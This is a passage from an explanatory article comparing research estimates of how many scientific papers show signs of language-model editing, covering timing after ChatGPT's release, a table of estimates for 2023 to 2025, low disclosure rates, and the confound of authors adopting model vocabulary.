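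Preprints are a better guide to timing because authors post them soon after writing them. In Liang and colleagues' data, which are mostly preprints, the sharp increase begins around the end of April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release and six weeks after GPT-4's. Authors may have needed time to adopt ChatGPT, and a paper started with its help in December could easily have taken until spring to finish.

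Holzwarth and colleagues studied biomedical papers, mostly from journals, and see use rising from early 2023. They estimate that it reached 9% of abstracts and 19% of full papers for the year as a whole. If use rose in a straight line from zero in January, and papers came out evenly through the year, the share up to mid-March would be about a fifth of the annual average, or about 2% of abstracts and 4% of full papers. The standard errors of the annual figures are 2 and 5 percentage points, so these early shares can't be distinguished from zero. They may also be too high, because use seems to have grown faster later in the year.

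Even for the whole of 2023, the estimates differ by a factor of more than ten.

| Estimate | Text | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | Full papers, all fields | 1.2% to 1.6% | over 10% | |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | | at least 13.5% | |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% |
| Siler | Full papers from four publishers | 12% | 36% | 57% |
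| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 19% | 52% | 77% |

Gray's figures are low because the method is conservative. It counts only growth beyond the fastest a word showed in any year up to 2022. "Additionally", for example, had never grown by more than 9% in a year, then grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For 2023, Gray also counted only papers with at least two marker words. As a control, Gray tracked "red", "blue" and "yellow", words with no obvious connection to language model use. The number of papers containing at least two of them showed no surplus in 2024.

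Far fewer papers disclosed using generative AI than even the lowest estimate implies. That estimate, 1.2% of several million papers a year, amounts to tens of thousands, but Gray cites a search of two large databases that found fewer than 500 papers from 2023 acknowledging generative AI. Liang and colleagues read 200 computer science preprints from February 2024 and found two that disclosed using it.

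### Current estimates and borrowed vocabulary

Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of a language model by December 2025. One edited passage can be enough for a paper to count, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the text models wrote. In 255-word excerpts, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. For 2025 as a whole, the estimate was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest, which suggests that many authors use the models for help with English.

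The main objection is that authors may have picked up the words the models overuse by reading their output. Kobak and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish words learned this way from words ChatGPT inserted, and they cite evidence that ChatGPT is influencing people's speech. They expect this effect to be much smaller and slower than that of direct editing, but they don't measure it.

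A change in people's own writing would not have to be large to affect estimates of model use. In Holzwarth and colleagues' comparison of countries, 95% of papers from 2025 contained at least one marker word. They estimate that models had edited 68% of the papers, which implies that about 84% would have contained a marker word without any models. If changes in people's own writing had raised that share to 90%, the estimate would drop to (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 50%.

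Some authors have avoided the models' words. Gray reports that several well-known markers suddenly became less common in spring 2024, just after the first studies publicised them, while lesser-known ones kept rising. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, found that "underscore" and related words had become up to 29 times as common, but that some marker terms declined between 2024 and 2025. Newer models that favour different words could also explain part of that decline.

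Borrowed vocabulary is much less of a problem for early 2023, because researchers had had only a few months to pick up words from ChatGPT's prose, and hardly any of that prose had appeared in journals.
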